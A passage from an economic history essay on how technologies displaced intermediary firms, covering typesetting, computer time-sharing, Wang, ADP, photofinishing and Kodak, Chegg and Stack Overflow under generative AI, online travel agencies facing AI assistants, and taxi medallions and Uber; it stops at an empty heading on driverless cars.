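Even the makers' protection depended on fonts being tied to machines. PostScript separated them, and by 1988, according to Typotheque's *New Faces*, anyone with the right desktop tools could make type. Tripsas's data end in 1990, too early to show the full effect. Linotype's fonts outlasted its position as a machine maker, and it was a font business by the time the font company Monotype Imaging bought it in 2006.

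An established firm can also choose a less promising technology because it preserves the value of assets such as a sales force. Wu and colleagues built a mathematical model in which this choice is sensible. One of their illustrations is National Cash Register, which bought an early computer company in 1953. A senior engineer recalled that talk of a binary machine scared the salesmen, and under pressure from headquarters the engineers designed a version that used decimal arithmetic. The company survived, but only after a deep crisis and decades of restructuring.

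### Renting time on a computer

Computer service bureaus played a similar role to typesetting services. Companies once employed rooms of clerks to work out wages, invoices and accounts with pen, paper and desk calculators. Early computers could do this work, but few companies could afford one, so service bureaus bought or leased a machine and ran their customers' work on it. A customer sent in forms or punched cards and got back a finished payroll or ledger.

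Time-sharing eliminated the wait. Each customer had a terminal connected by telephone line to a distant computer, which switched between users so quickly that each seemed to have it alone. MIT's Project MAC was one of the first to work on the technique, according to Quartz, and General Electric and Control Data soon sold it commercially. When the two companies introduced new systems in the 1960s, Time reported that one large computer could serve as many as 500 widely separated customers. Most small and medium-sized companies still found their own computer too expensive, and the suppliers hoped to sell computing much as a utility sells light or gas.

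Time-sharing fits the definition of a replacing intermediary less well than the older bureaus do. A payroll bureau did the clerks' calculations and returned the results, while many time-sharing customers had their own staff work at the terminal and paid mainly for computer time. This made time-sharing firms more vulnerable to a fall in the price of computers.

Time-sharing was a major part of the computer services industry until the early 1980s, when the personal computer began to make it obsolete (Campbell-Kelly and Garcia-Swartz, 2008, *Economic Perspectives on the History of the Computer Time-Sharing Industry, 1965-1985*). In the make-or-buy formula, the fixed cost of having a computer fell from the price of a large machine to a few thousand dollars, and the cost of each extra calculation fell too. A manager who tried ten versions of a budget on a time-shared computer paid for all ten.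 VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet program, went on sale for the Apple II in 1979 and let managers try extra versions at no charge.

Some time-sharing firms found something else to sell. CompuServe, which started in Ohio in 1969, had computers and telephone connections that its business customers barely used at night. In 1979 it began selling evening access to people with home computers, and it grew into one of the largest online services in the United States. Its network had become more valuable than its computing power. In the 1990s the company lost the online market too, to America Online and the open internet.

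The personal computer benefited Intel, Microsoft and the customers who no longer paid for computing by the hour. Companies now rent computing again, from Amazon, Microsoft and other cloud suppliers. Quartz traces this cloud computing to the time-sharing of the 1960s. But most of the firms that had lost the rental business did not benefit from its return. General Electric and Control Data, for example, are not among the leading cloud suppliers.

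### Wang and the typing pool

Large offices used to send letters and reports to a typing pool, where changing a sentence could mean retyping a whole page. In 1976 Wang Laboratories, which had made electronic calculators, introduced a screen-based word processor. Typists could correct text before printing it, and several could share one system's storage and printers, so a pool could produce the same documents with fewer people. Wang soon led the market, and its annual revenue reached about $3 billion in the late 1980s, though by then it also sold general-purpose office computers.

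Wang made machines, so its closest counterpart in typesetting is Linotype, not a typesetting shop. Wang's computers were designed mainly for word processing. By the mid-1980s, an ordinary personal computer could do that job with a program such as WordPerfect, which listed at $495, and could also run a spreadsheet. Managers and professionals also began to type their own documents, which left less work for the typing pool. Wang launched a personal computer in 1982, but it couldn't run much of the software written for IBM's.

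Wang lost $424 million in its 1989 financial year and filed for bankruptcy protection in August 1992. Cheap word processing was one cause, but the company had also borrowed heavily, and its founder, An Wang, had put his son in charge with poor results. Other makers of mid-sized computers were in trouble at the same time. The company came out of bankruptcy smaller and sold mostly software and services.

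WordPerfect and later Microsoft gained, along with the makers of IBM-compatible computers. Wang had nothing comparable to Linotype's fonts. Wang's customers liked the way its word processor worked, but some other companies wrote software that worked similarly.

### Why ADP survived

Payroll was one of the most common jobs for a computer bureau. ADP, which Henry Taub founded in New Jersey in 1949 as Automatic Payrolls, kept growing even though payroll seems an obvious job to take in-house. The arithmetic is simple, and by the early 1980s a personal computer could handle the wages of a small company. ADP's revenue still passed $1 billion a year in the mid-1980s, as time-sharing was collapsing, and reached about $20 billion in its 2025 financial year.

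ADP sold tax compliance as well as calculation. An American employer has to withhold federal tax, and often state and local taxes as well, then pay each authority on time and file the right forms. The rules change every year, and mistakes bring penalties. An employer that bought a cheap computer still had to keep up with the rules, while ADP could study a change once and apply it for thousands of employers. Doing without ADP therefore remained expensive even after computer prices fell.

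ADP also collects wages and taxes from employers before it has to pay them out, and earns interest on the balance until then. That interest came to more than $1 billion in the 2025 financial year. Changing supplier is a nuisance for the employer, and an error would upset the whole workforce on payday. Customers who bought personal computers could use them to send ADP their employees' hours.

Paychex's history suggests that the kind of work mattered more than anything specific to ADP. Paychex began in 1971, concentrated on small employers and also prospered through the arrival of the personal computer. But ADP bought many smaller payroll bureaus over the years, so plenty of firms in the same business did not stay independent. Some employers did bring payroll in-house with software such as Intuit's QuickBooks. Many of them then paid for regular tax-table updates, so they were still buying part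 of what ADP sold.

ADP is a difficult case for premise 2, which says that intermediaries that replaced a profession fall when the scarce thing they supply becomes cheap. Calculation became almost free, yet ADP did well. The premise still holds if ADP's scarce thing was knowledge of the tax rules, which never became cheap. But anyone can defend the premise this way by deciding afterwards what a firm's scarce thing was.

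A fairer test is to ask, before the outcome is known, what customers would still need from the firm if they had the new equipment for free. For ADP in 1980, the answer would have included tax filing. Many time-sharing customers would have needed very little. But the test could easily have given the wrong answer for typesetting in 1984, because a sensible observer would have said that customers still needed a typesetter's skill with spacing and page breaks. They did need it to get pages as good as before, but many decided to accept worse ones. An employer can't decide to accept less accurate payroll tax filings, because the government determines what counts as correct.

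## When a new product removes the need: photofinishing and homework help

Designers with a Macintosh still had to set type, and they did it themselves. Owners of digital cameras had no film to develop, so nobody took over the photofinishers' work when film disappeared. Some of those photofinishers had already lost customers in the 1980s to shops that developed film faster.

### From painted portraits to snapshots

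Before 1839, a family that wanted a portrait usually paid a painter or an artist who cut cheap silhouettes. The daguerreotype, the first practical photograph, gave a more exact likeness for less money. Miniature-portrait painters lost most of their trade within a few decades, and some became photographers or coloured photographs by hand.

Studio photography was a skilled occupation too. With the wet-plate process of the 1850s, a photographer had only minutes to coat a glass plate with chemicals, expose it and develop it before it dried, and few amateurs tried it.

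George Eastman's Kodak camera of 1888 made that skill unnecessary for ordinary pictures. It cost $25 and came loaded with film for 100 photographs. The owner posted the whole camera to the factory in Rochester, New York. For $10, the factory developed the film, made the prints and returned the camera with a new roll. Kodak fits the definition of a replacing intermediary fairly well because its staff did the darkroom work that a photographer used to do. Studios continued to photograph weddings and take formal portraits.

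Photo booths took some of the studios' cheapest work. Anatol Josepho, who had run a studio in Shanghai, opened a coin-operated booth in Manhattan in 1925. According to Egan's *Pictures For Everyone* (2017), up to 7,500 people a day paid a quarter for a strip of eight pictures, and within two years investors had bought the patent for a reported $1 million.

For decades Kodak sold its colour film at a price that included developing. A 1954 antitrust settlement with the US government required the company to sell the two separately and license its process to competitors, which opened colour work to independent photofinishers. Customers left their film at a drugstore, which sent it to a laboratory, and the prints came back some days later.

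### Fotomat and the one-hour lab

Fotomat shortened the wait for prints to one day. Drivers handed their film to a single employee in a tiny kiosk in a shopping-centre car park, and a courier took it to a lab. According to Mental Floss' *Overexposed*, the company opened 1,800 kiosks in its first 18 months and had more than 4,000 by the early 1980s. Egan gives its 1983 revenue as $236.7 million, or about $60,000 a kiosk if it still had roughly 4,000.

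By then, a shop could buy a minilab for $50,000 to $100,000. The machine developed and printed a roll of film on site in about an hour. Mental Floss reports that the number of places with minilabs grew from 600 in 1980 to 14,700 in 1988, while Fotomat's share of photo processing fell from 18 per cent to 2 per cent.

Early one-hour shops charged almost twice as much as overnight services, so Fotomat didn't lose on price at first. Then pharmacies and supermarkets bought minilabs and used photo processing as a loss leader, a service sold at little or no profit to bring people into the store. Customers could shop while they waited. Fotomat sold little except film and processing, so it couldn't make up for cheap processing by selling groceries or filling prescriptions.

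Fotomat did some of the damage itself by opening kiosks so close together that they took each other's customers. In 1981 its chief executive, Richard Irwin, told *The New York Times* that "the biggest single factor was our own ineptitude". Minilabs were still rare then, so they can't explain the company's early trouble, but they are a much better explanation for its decline over the rest of the decade, which left it with about 800 kiosks in 1990.

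Fotomat is a weak example of second displacement because it took business from slower photo counters rather than from a profession, and lost it to shops that did the same job better. The wholesale laboratories are a closer match for the typesetting firms, because a pharmacy that used to send its film away could now buy a machine and process it in the store.

Wholesale labs lasted longer than typesetting shops. Egan puts American retail photofinishing at $4.5 billion a year by the end of the 1980s, with one-hour processing making up almost a third. Many people were willing to wait a few days to pay less. Kodak expanded its wholesale business in 1988 by combining its labs with those of Fuqua Industries to form Qualex, the largest wholesale photofinisher in the United States. It bought out its partner in 1994.

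### Cameras without film

Digital cameras became common around 2000, and phones with good cameras followed within a decade. Newser's *Here's a Business That Really, Really Died* (2015), which summarises a Bloomberg article, reports that the number of one-hour photo shops in the United States had fallen by 94 per cent since 1998. No other business category in the US Census had shrunk as much.

The census category behind that figure covers only businesses that mainly do one-hour processing, so it leaves out minilabs in pharmacies. Pharmacies and supermarkets had begun competing with these specialist shops before digital cameras arrived, so part of the fall may reflect that competition. Pharmacy labs soon had much less film to develop too.

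Minilabs could have survived the change, since modern ones make up to 650 standard prints an hour from digital files, but customers wanted far fewer prints. Film users had to pay to develop a roll of 24 or 36 pictures before they could see which were any good, while digital camera users could check the screen, delete the failures and perhaps print two or three. Some people took the work in-house by printing at home, but most pictures were never printed. In the make-or-buy formula, *q* fell sharply for photofinishers even though people were taking many more photographs.

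Digital cameras removed customers' need for prints from a photo shop, though in 1995 prints would have seemed the obvious thing that someone with a free digital camera would still need from one. Expecting designers in 1984 to keep paying for a typesetter's spacing would have been equally wrong.

Phone makers gained from this because a better camera became a reason to buy a new phone. But no company earned nearly as much from storing family snapshots as photofinishers had earned from processing film. People kept much of the money they used to spend on film and prints.

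### Kodak and Fujifilm

A digital picture needs neither film nor developing, so Kodak and the photofinishers lost the same customers at the same time. Film makers therefore didn't benefit from being further up the supply chain, unlike the makers of typesetting machines, whose fonts were still useful after the typesetting shops had gone. Konica, the Japanese film maker that had bought Fotomat, announced in 2006 that it would give up film and cameras.

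Kodak engineer Steven Sasson built a digital camera in 1975, and by 2005 Kodak was among the leading sellers of digital cameras in the United States. But these cameras earned much less than film. Film customers came back every few weeks, while someone who bought a digital camera might not buy another for years, and Kodak had to compete for that sale with electronics companies such as Canon and Sony. Kodak closed the Qualex labs during the 2000s, filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2012 and came out the next year as a much smaller company that mainly served commercial printers.

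Fujifilm's film sales collapsed in the same years, but the company grew. It used its knowledge of chemistry and thin coatings to make protective films for liquid-crystal screens, and expanded in medical equipment, drugs and cosmetics. It also makes magnetic tape for storing data, which is another coated film. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Fujifilm planned to invest about 10 billion yen to raise its tape capacity fivefold.

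Kodak once owned businesses similar to Fujifilm's, so the usual lesson that Fujifilm adapted and Kodak didn't is only partly right. Kodak spun off its chemicals division as Eastman Chemical in 1994, sold its drug business the same year and sold its medical imaging business in 2007. Its shareholders received the shares in Eastman Chemical, which is now much larger than Kodak. Those who kept both stocks had some of the diversification that Fujifilm's shareholders got from one company.

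Both companies lost their position in photography, so Fujifilm isn't a counterexample to the claim that the next technology displaces such firms. But its history shows that a company's skills can be worth more than its position. The owners of a displaced business may therefore still do well, which matters for premise 5, about who holds wealth and power afterwards.

### Chegg

In some more recent cases, the second technology is generative AI. The best known is Chegg, which began by renting textbooks to American students. Its main product later became Chegg Study, a subscription that gave students a large library of worked answers and let them send new questions to freelance experts at any hour. It cost about $16 a month in 2023, less than most private tutors charge for an hour.

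Chegg's growth had stalled before ChatGPT gave students a free alternative on 30 November 2022. Its revenue fell 1 per cent that year, to $766.9 million. Chegg reported 5.0 million subscribers in the fourth quarter, and its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said on the *CHGG Q4 2022 Earnings Call* that it had more than 8 million over the whole year.

In May 2023 Chegg warned that ChatGPT was slowing new customer sign-ups, and its shares fell 48 per cent. Lutz (2025), in *Chegg's CEO once said he's the 'poster child' for AI shock*, describes the plan Rosensweig presented that summer to offer CheggMate, an AI tutor trained on the company's own collection of checked questions and answers.

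Chegg had 2.6 million subscribers in the second quarter of 2025, 40 per cent fewer than a year earlier. It cut 22 per cent of its workforce that May, according to IBTimes UK's *EdTech Giant Chegg Slashes 45% of Workforce as AI Upends Business*, and in October it said it would cut another 388 jobs, about 45 per cent of its remaining staff. Chegg (2026) reported revenue of $376.9 million for 2025, less than half the 2022 figure, and disclosed that the New York Stock Exchange had sent it a delisting notice.

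Chegg's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $46.5 million, down 40 per cent from a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026). Revenue from the part of the company that includes homework help fell by half, from $60.2 million to $30.0 million. Chegg's forecast for the fourth quarter is about 81 per cent below the $205.2 million it earned in the last quarter of 2022. FinancialContent's *Chegg's (NYSE:CHGG) Q3 2026* (2026) puts Chegg's stock-market value at about $74 million.

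In a statement quoted in Reuters' *Chegg to lay off 45% of workforce as AI disruption hits business* (2025), Chegg blames the "new realities of AI and reduced traffic from Google to content publishers". Students ask chatbots, and those who still search Google often find an AI-written answer above the links, so fewer click through to Chegg. Chegg (2025) told investors that the lost traffic reduced subscriptions and advertising.

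Google's role could be a case of a platform owner harming a smaller firm, and Chegg sued Google over it in February 2025. Chegg's figures don't separate the effect of Google's AI answers from that of free chatbots. Chegg says that subscribers tend to stay, so most of the loss must come from students who never sign up, but either cause would produce that result. However, Chegg warned about ChatGPT a year before Google showed AI answers to American users generally, and free chatbots would have been available whatever Google did. Chatbots alone would probably have displaced much of Chegg's business, though perhaps more slowly.

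Chegg only partly fits the definition of a replacing intermediary. It paid experts, charged students and kept the difference, but it never replaced tutors the way typesetting machines replaced hand compositors. Private tutoring continues, and many subscribers would never have hired a tutor. Students also still need homework help but now get it from OpenAI or Google, so Chegg's loss is more like Fotomat's than the one-hour photo shops'.

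CheggMate is relevant to premise 3, the claim that AI application firms depend on a scarcity that the next technology will end. Chegg had a great deal of private data, which is supposed to help protect such firms. But its library of answers explained standard course material also found in textbooks and on the web, so a general model could write new answers without having seen Chegg's. A hospital's patient records are private in a stronger sense, because nobody can work out their contents from public sources.

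Chegg might still survive as a company. By September 2026 it had paid off its convertible debt, and it now runs the homework business mainly for the cash it generates. The businesses meant to replace it have yet to grow much. In February 2026 Rosensweig forecast double-digit growth for the division that sells skills courses, but that division's third-quarter revenue was 6 per cent lower than a year before. In August, Chegg (2026) set out its newest plan, to help students find internships and jobs by matching them with employers, tailoring their résumés and drafting their cover letters, though a general chatbot can already do some of this.

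### Stack Overflow

The programming site Stack Overflow opened in 2008 and took readers from technical books. Programmers post questions, volunteers answer them, and anyone can read the results for free. The technology investor Prosus bought the company for $1.8 billion in June 2021. The question counts below come from the site's public database, as reported in PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026).

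| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (highest year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

Programmers posted 1,442 questions in July 2026, down from 207,204 in March 2014, the busiest month. The database leaves out deleted questions, and older ones have had more time to be deleted, so the true fall is probably a little steeper. The database also doesn't measure how many people still read the old answers.

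ChatGPT can't have caused all of this. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of the decline to around 2014, eight years before ChatGPT. Many newcomers found the site unwelcoming. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, which found that 49 per cent ran into an obstacle such as closure, no response or an unexplained negative score.

*LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) found 674,425 questions in the five months before ChatGPT's release and 578,115 in the five months after, a fall of 14 per cent. This simple comparison can't separate ChatGPT's effect from that of the existing decline or the time of year.

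*Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) uses a stronger design called difference-in-differences. It compares the change in weekly posts on Stack Overflow with the change on four sites where ChatGPT was a poorer substitute: the Russian and Chinese counterparts of Stack Overflow and two mathematics sites. If posting on all five sites would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT, the extra fall on Stack Overflow is the effect of ChatGPT. The paper estimates that ChatGPT reduced posts on Stack Overflow by 15.6 per cent on average, and that the reduction reached about 25 per cent by the end of April 2023. If ChatGPT also reduced posting on the comparison sites, the true effect was larger.

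That comparison could mislead if something specific to Stack Overflow, such as its moderation, worsened at the same time. *Impact of the Availability of ChatGPT on Software Development* (2024) describes a study by Gallea that avoids most of this problem by comparing Stack Overflow questions about two programming languages, Python and R, which come under the same rules and moderators. However, the estimate leaves out any effect ChatGPT had on both languages equally.

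None of these studies covers the years in which the site lost almost all its remaining questions. Between 2020 and 2022, the annual number of questions fell by about 15 per cent a year. At that rate there would have been about 817,000 in 2025, but there were only 108,981. By this rough calculation, the earlier trend accounts for about two-fifths of the fall since 2022, which leaves three-fifths for AI and anything else that changed. The split is very uncertain, partly because the pandemic had raised the 2020 figure, so the earlier trend may be too steep. A decline can also cause further decline, because experts leave when there is little to answer and the remaining questions then wait longer for a reply.

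*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which questions disappeared, using more than two million questions from 2020 to 2025. An AI model graded a sample of 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33 per cent of the total before ChatGPT to 7 per cent three years after its release, while advanced ones rose from 15 per cent to 54 per cent. The loss of easier questions was concentrated in popular topics, on which AI models had plenty of training data. The study compared trends before and after ChatGPT's release without a comparison site, but the same test on the years 2019 to 2022 showed no similar shift in topics.

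One would expect this pattern if programmers asked a chatbot the questions it could answer. But hard questions also declined, though more slowly than easier ones. Applied to the whole site, these percentages imply about 200,000 advanced questions in 2022 and fewer than 60,000 in 2025, a drop of at least 70 per cent.

An earlier study by Sharma and Li had more hopeful results. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, they examined 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 and found that those combining topics in new ways rose by 3.9 per cent after ChatGPT's release, or about 1,672 more a month. By July 2026 the entire site was receiving fewer new questions a month than that increase.

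The company had also expected AI to help it. In a 2023 post about its traffic, Stack Overflow predicted that AI would bring more people into programming and that they "will be asking new questions". It noted that only 42 per cent of the developers in its survey trusted the accuracy of AI tools. By 2025, 84 per cent of survey respondents were using such tools or planning to, and they posted few of their questions on the site.

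Stack Overflow fits the definition of a replacing intermediary less well than Chegg does. It didn't pay the people who answered or charge the people who asked, so it had no margin between the two to lose. It may have saved companies some money on books, training and consultants, but it didn't replace programmers. It is better evidence of how quickly users can leave than of what happens to firms that replaced a profession.

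Stack Overflow's business has held up better than its question volume, because the company also sells to employers and AI developers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?* mentions Teams, a private version of the site where a company's staff can ask each other about internal systems. A public chatbot can't answer those questions, although an AI model connected to the company's own documents might. Stack Overflow also licenses its archive, and in 2024 it agreed to supply OpenAI. PPC Land doubts that it has much bargaining power. The archive is under a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it on certain conditions, AI companies have already trained on it, and Stack Overflow now has very few new questions to sell.

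## When suppliers or platforms can reach the customer directly: travel and ride-hailing

Online travel agencies could lose their trade to hotels and airlines that sell directly to travellers, or to a new platform that brings the two sides together. Photo shops lost theirs because people stopped wanting prints, but people still want flights and hotel rooms and can't produce these for themselves. Uber faces a similar danger from companies that own driverless cars. Neither displacement has clearly happened yet.

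### How travel agents lost the airlines

In the early 1990s travel agents issued most American airline tickets. The airline usually paid the agent a commission of 10 per cent of the fare, and the traveller paid the agent nothing. In February 1995 Delta capped the commission at $50 for domestic return tickets, and other big airlines did the same. They lowered the rate to 8 per cent in 1997 and 5 per cent in 1999, and stopped paying standard commissions in 2002.

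Airlines first cut agents' commissions twenty months before Expedia opened, so online booking can't have caused that cut. A few airlines sold most of the tickets, and an agent who refused to deal with them would have had little left to sell. The web made the later cuts safer for the airlines because travellers could now buy without an agent. In 2001 five airlines launched their own online agency, Orbitz.

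Many agents began charging travellers a fee, which gave people with simple trips a reason to book online. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 124,000 employed travel agents in 2000 and fewer than 70,000 in 2019. Its survey leaves out the self-employed, who became a larger part of the trade, so the true fall was probably smaller. The attacks of September 2001 also hurt travel for several years. The remaining agents did more of their business in cruises, company travel and complicated holidays. Cruise lines kept paying them commission.

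### What online agencies earn, and why Google left them in place

Rich Barton founded Expedia inside Microsoft in 1996. Fast Company's *Expedia is preparing for a future beyond travel websites* describes the original idea as letting ordinary people plan and book trips without an agent. Expedia closely fits the definition of a replacing intermediary because its software does the agent's work of searching, comparing and booking. Booking Holdings, which owns Booking.com and Agoda, fits it closely too. Morningstar's *Booking Holdings Inc* ranks the company as the largest online travel agency by sales.

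Online agencies take their share of a booking in two ways. Under the agency model, the guest pays the hotel, which then pays the agency a commission, often about 15 per cent. Under the merchant model, the guest pays the online agency, which keeps its share and passes on the rest. Booking used to rely mainly on the agency model, but about 73 per cent of the value of the travel its customers book now goes through its own payment system, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can Plan the Trip but Booking Holdings Wants the Transaction* (2026).

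Booking's revenue was about 14 per cent of gross bookings in the second quarter of 2026 and 18 per cent in the third, after an adjustment for a regulatory charge. The difference is mostly because customers book summer holidays in spring, while Booking records most of the revenue when they travel.

Hotels accept these rates because many of them are small and far from their customers. A family hotel in Lisbon can't afford to advertise in Seoul, but it can pay for each Korean guest who arrives. Airlines are fewer and better known, so they need agencies less, and hotel rooms have been far more profitable for the online agencies than flights.

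Google once seemed likely to displace these companies. In 2011 it completed its $700 million purchase of ITA Software, whose program ran fare searches for many websites, and launched its own flight and hotel search. It later let people complete some bookings on Google, but dropped that feature in the early 2020s.

Google had good reasons not to become a travel agency. Booking spent about $4.4 billion on performance marketing in 2019, mostly on pay-per-click ads, and Google was the main seller. To come out ahead, Google would have had to replace that income and hire people to deal with cancelled flights and overbooked hotels. Competition regulators were also already investigating how Google treated rival search services.

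Google took part of the online travel agencies' margin without displacing them. In November 2019, Expedia's shares fell 27 per cent in a day and those of the review site TripAdvisor fell 22 per cent, after both companies told investors that they were getting fewer free visits from Google and had to buy more advertising.

### Assistants that plan and book

AI assistants could replace Google as the place where travellers start their search. A traveller can describe a trip in a sentence, ask follow-up questions and get a short list instead of pages of links. OpenAI added apps from other companies to ChatGPT in October 2025, and PhocusWire (2025) lists Expedia and Booking.com among the first partners.

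Hotel chains can sell through assistants too. When Google described its plans for AI booking in November 2025, it named partners including Marriott, IHG, Choice and Wyndham, as well as the two big online agencies. Smaller hotels need a supplier to make the connection for them. In March 2026 Skift reported that Aven, formerly the hotel unit of the travel-technology company Sabre, was adding MCP to the reservation system that thousands of hotels use. MCP is a standard way to connect AI models to other software. An assistant could then check a hotel's rooms and prices without going through Booking.

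In its annual filing, published in February 2026, Expedia described AI assistants that book travel as a competitive risk for the first time. According to Hospitality.today's *Expedia flags agentic AI as a competitive turning point* (2026), Expedia listed the risks that travellers might visit its own sites less, that AI companies might copy its prices and hotel descriptions, and that it was unclear who would be responsible if a customer disputed a booking made by an outside assistant. Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the new wording is weak evidence that Expedia expects to lose its business.

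OpenAI's retreat in March from sales inside ChatGPT suggested the opposite. Skift reported that OpenAI had built the checkout system but couldn't get users to buy. The day before, Skift had quoted Booking's chief financial officer as saying that AI wasn't "really a risk at all".

Booking and Expedia were both still growing in the third quarter of 2026. The Booking figures below come from 24/7 Wall St.'s *Booking Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) and a more detailed Chinese report, 金融界's *Booking(BKNG.US)三季度总预订额545亿美元超预期* (2026) (roughly, "Booking's third-quarter gross bookings of $54.5 billion beat expectations"). The Expedia figures come from EconoTimes' *Expedia CEO Says AI Agents Have Yet to Change Booking Habits* (2026). The shares that came from AI assistants are from PYMNTS and Fast Company, and date from earlier in the year.

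| | Booking | Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in gross bookings | 10% | 11% |
| Growth in revenue | 9% adjusted, −1% reported | 12% |
| Business from AI assistants | Under 1% of room nights | Under 1.5% of traffic |
| Forecast for the fourth quarter | Room nights up 1–3% | Revenue of $3.69–3.75 billion |

Booking's reported revenue fell only because it deducted $900 million for a matter with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency. Booking and Expedia both blamed their cautious forecasts on events such as the conflict in the Middle East. Expedia's shares fell about 12 per cent, while Booking's rose 12.5 per cent, though FinancialContent's *Why is Booking (BKNG) stock soaring today* (2026) notes that Booking's shares were still 19 per cent lower than at the start of the year.

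The small share of business from AI assistants is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes only people who arrive from a chatbot. It leaves out those who choose a hotel with ChatGPT and then open the Booking app to pay, and it can't include those who go from the chatbot to the hotel's own website.

Booking's costs are a better place to look for early damage. If assistants were squeezing the company, it would have to spend more to win each customer, or hotels would be able to pay it less. In the third quarter its marketing cost 4.8 per cent of gross bookings, up from 4.7 per cent a year earlier. Adjusted revenue grew almost as fast as gross bookings, so the share of bookings it keeps as revenue barely changed. Chegg's sign-ups were suffering within six months of ChatGPT's release, while Booking's business shows little sign of harm after four years. The two businesses differ, though,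 because a chatbot can write a homework answer by itself but needs a hotel to supply a room.

### Who pays the assistant

Much could depend on how the assistants earn money. If they are free for travellers and funded by advertising, an AI company is in much the same position as Google. It can sell Booking and Expedia a prominent place in its answers, and it would lose those sales if it drove them out of business. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026.

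The online agencies could survive this and still become much less profitable. Booking's adjusted profit before interest, tax and depreciation was $4.6 billion in the third quarter, or about 8.4 per cent of gross bookings. Spending another percentage point of gross bookings on marketing would have cut that profit by $545 million, or about 12 per cent. If marketing had risen from 4.8 to 8 per cent of gross bookings, more than a third of the profit would have gone to whoever sold the advertisements.

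An assistant funded by subscriptions has reason to check the hotel's own price and recommend whichever deal is better, because travellers will keep paying for it only if it finds them good trips. Suppose a room costs $200 on Booking and the hotel pays $30 of that in commission. If the hotel offered the room directly for $185, it and the guest would each be $15 better off. Booking's contracts long prevented many hotels from undercutting it on their own websites. Booking dropped those terms in the European Economic Area in 2024 to comply with EU competition rules, so Europe is a likely place for such offers to appear first.

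A company can combine the two business models by showing advertisements to free users and selling subscriptions to others, and Google can do this across search and its Gemini assistant. An assistant could also charge hotels a commission, which would make it an online travel agency itself. Booking would then lose customers to a new intermediary instead of to the hotels. OpenAI's retreat makes this less likely for now. Since most people use chatbots without paying, advertising seems the more likely source of revenue for most travel searches. That makes online agencies more likely to earn lower margins than to be displaced.

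### Payments, refunds and trust

The online agencies reply that recommending a hotel is the easy part. PYMNTS points out that a language model can't on its own guarantee that a room is available, work out cancellation terms, convert currencies or pay several suppliers. Travellers also need someone to contact when a flight is cancelled or a refund doesn't arrive. Expedia's chief executive, Ariane Gorin, told Fast Company that two-thirds of its bookings come from people who go directly to the company, so most of its bookings don't depend on a search engine or chatbot.

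Expedia also has survey evidence for this view. Nearly 68 per cent of travellers said they would rather book through an established travel company than an AI chatbot, and only 8 per cent felt comfortable booking directly on an AI platform. Expedia has an interest in that result, but OpenAI's failure to get people to buy inside ChatGPT is consistent with it. The reluctance may not last. Barton recalls that Expedia's hardest problem in the 1990s was getting people to trust the internet with their credit cards, which they soon did.

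Booking's reputation for safety is also in question. In October 2026 the European Commission opened formal proceedings into whether Booking.com had done enough about fake listings and phishing scams, and whether it clearly labelled hotels that had paid to rank higher in its results.

Christian Watts, who runs the travel-software company Magpie, argues in PhocusWire (2026) that most of the online agencies' advantages are shallow. People join loyalty schemes and accept slightly worse deals because comparing dozens of sites is tedious. An AI assistant can do the comparison for them, counting loyalty points as one more discount. Owners who list an unusual house on only one site will add a direct booking link once assistants bring them guests. Assistants can also combine flights, hotels and transfers into one purchase, as Google has started to do with its Universal Cart.

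Mario Gavira of the travel company Travelier asked 250 travel-marketing executives whether they had tracked any booking that an AI agent made from start to finish, and one raised a hand. Watts replies that a similar question about mobile phones in 2008 would have got a similar response, and that online agencies lose influence as soon as people choose their hotels in a chatbot, whoever takes the payment.

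That objection is stronger against loyalty schemes than against customer service. An assistant can find the cheapest room, but someone still has to sort out the problem if the hotel gives that room to somebody else. A large hotel chain can do this itself, but a small hotel may not answer the phone in the guest's language. Even Watts expects the largest online agencies to be safe for a while, because their sites already work well and Google will keep selling advertisements. He thinks the smaller ones, which can't match their spending, will be left with little or nothing.

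If the large agencies lose customers' attention, they can still supply the companies that gain it. Expedia already supplies hotel rooms and booking systems to banks, airlines and other companies, and Gorin is happy to call this "the plumbing". Skift's *Famous vs. Indispensable* (2025) argues that AI may force Expedia and Booking to choose between being a brand that travellers visit and a supplier they never see. A supplier usually shares its commission with the company that deals directly with the customer, so an agency's margin could shrink even if its bookings kept growing.

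Uber is one of the companies that Expedia now supplies. Uber has the customers, and Expedia supplies the hotel bookings they make in Uber's app. In its main business, Uber could become the supplier, providing rides to customers who book through another company.

### From taxi licences to Uber

The law and their own skill used to protect taxi drivers from competition. New York allowed only 13,587 yellow cabs, and each needed a permit, called a medallion, that its owner could sell or lease. The most famous example of skill is in London, where black-cab drivers spend years memorising some 25,000 streets for an exam called the Knowledge.

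Satellite navigation gave any driver with a phone a usable substitute for the Knowledge. Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with licensed limousines and began to let ordinary drivers use their own cars in 2012. Because passengers booked through an app instead of hailing a cab in the street, Uber could often argue that taxi limits didn't apply to it. New York medallions that had sold for more than $1 million in 2014 were worth less than $200,000 by 2018. Uber wasn't the only cause of the fall, because reckless lending had helped push the price up.

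Drivers lost less than medallion owners did. *Drivers of Disruption?* (Berger, Chen and Frey, 2018) compared American cities before and after Uber arrived and found that the hourly earnings of employed taxi drivers fell by about 10 per cent, while their employment did not fall and the number of self-employed drivers rose sharply. Uber mostly made the work easier to enter. In 2022 it agreed to list New York's yellow cabs in its app, so part of the trade it had weakened began supplying rides to its customers.

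In the third quarter of 2025, Uber handled 3.5 billion trips and deliveries worth $49.7 billion. Its revenue was $13.5 billion, about 27 per cent of that value. That percentage somewhat overstates the share Uber keeps, because in some countries it counts the whole fare as revenue and then pays the driver out of it.

### Driverless cars with and without Uber

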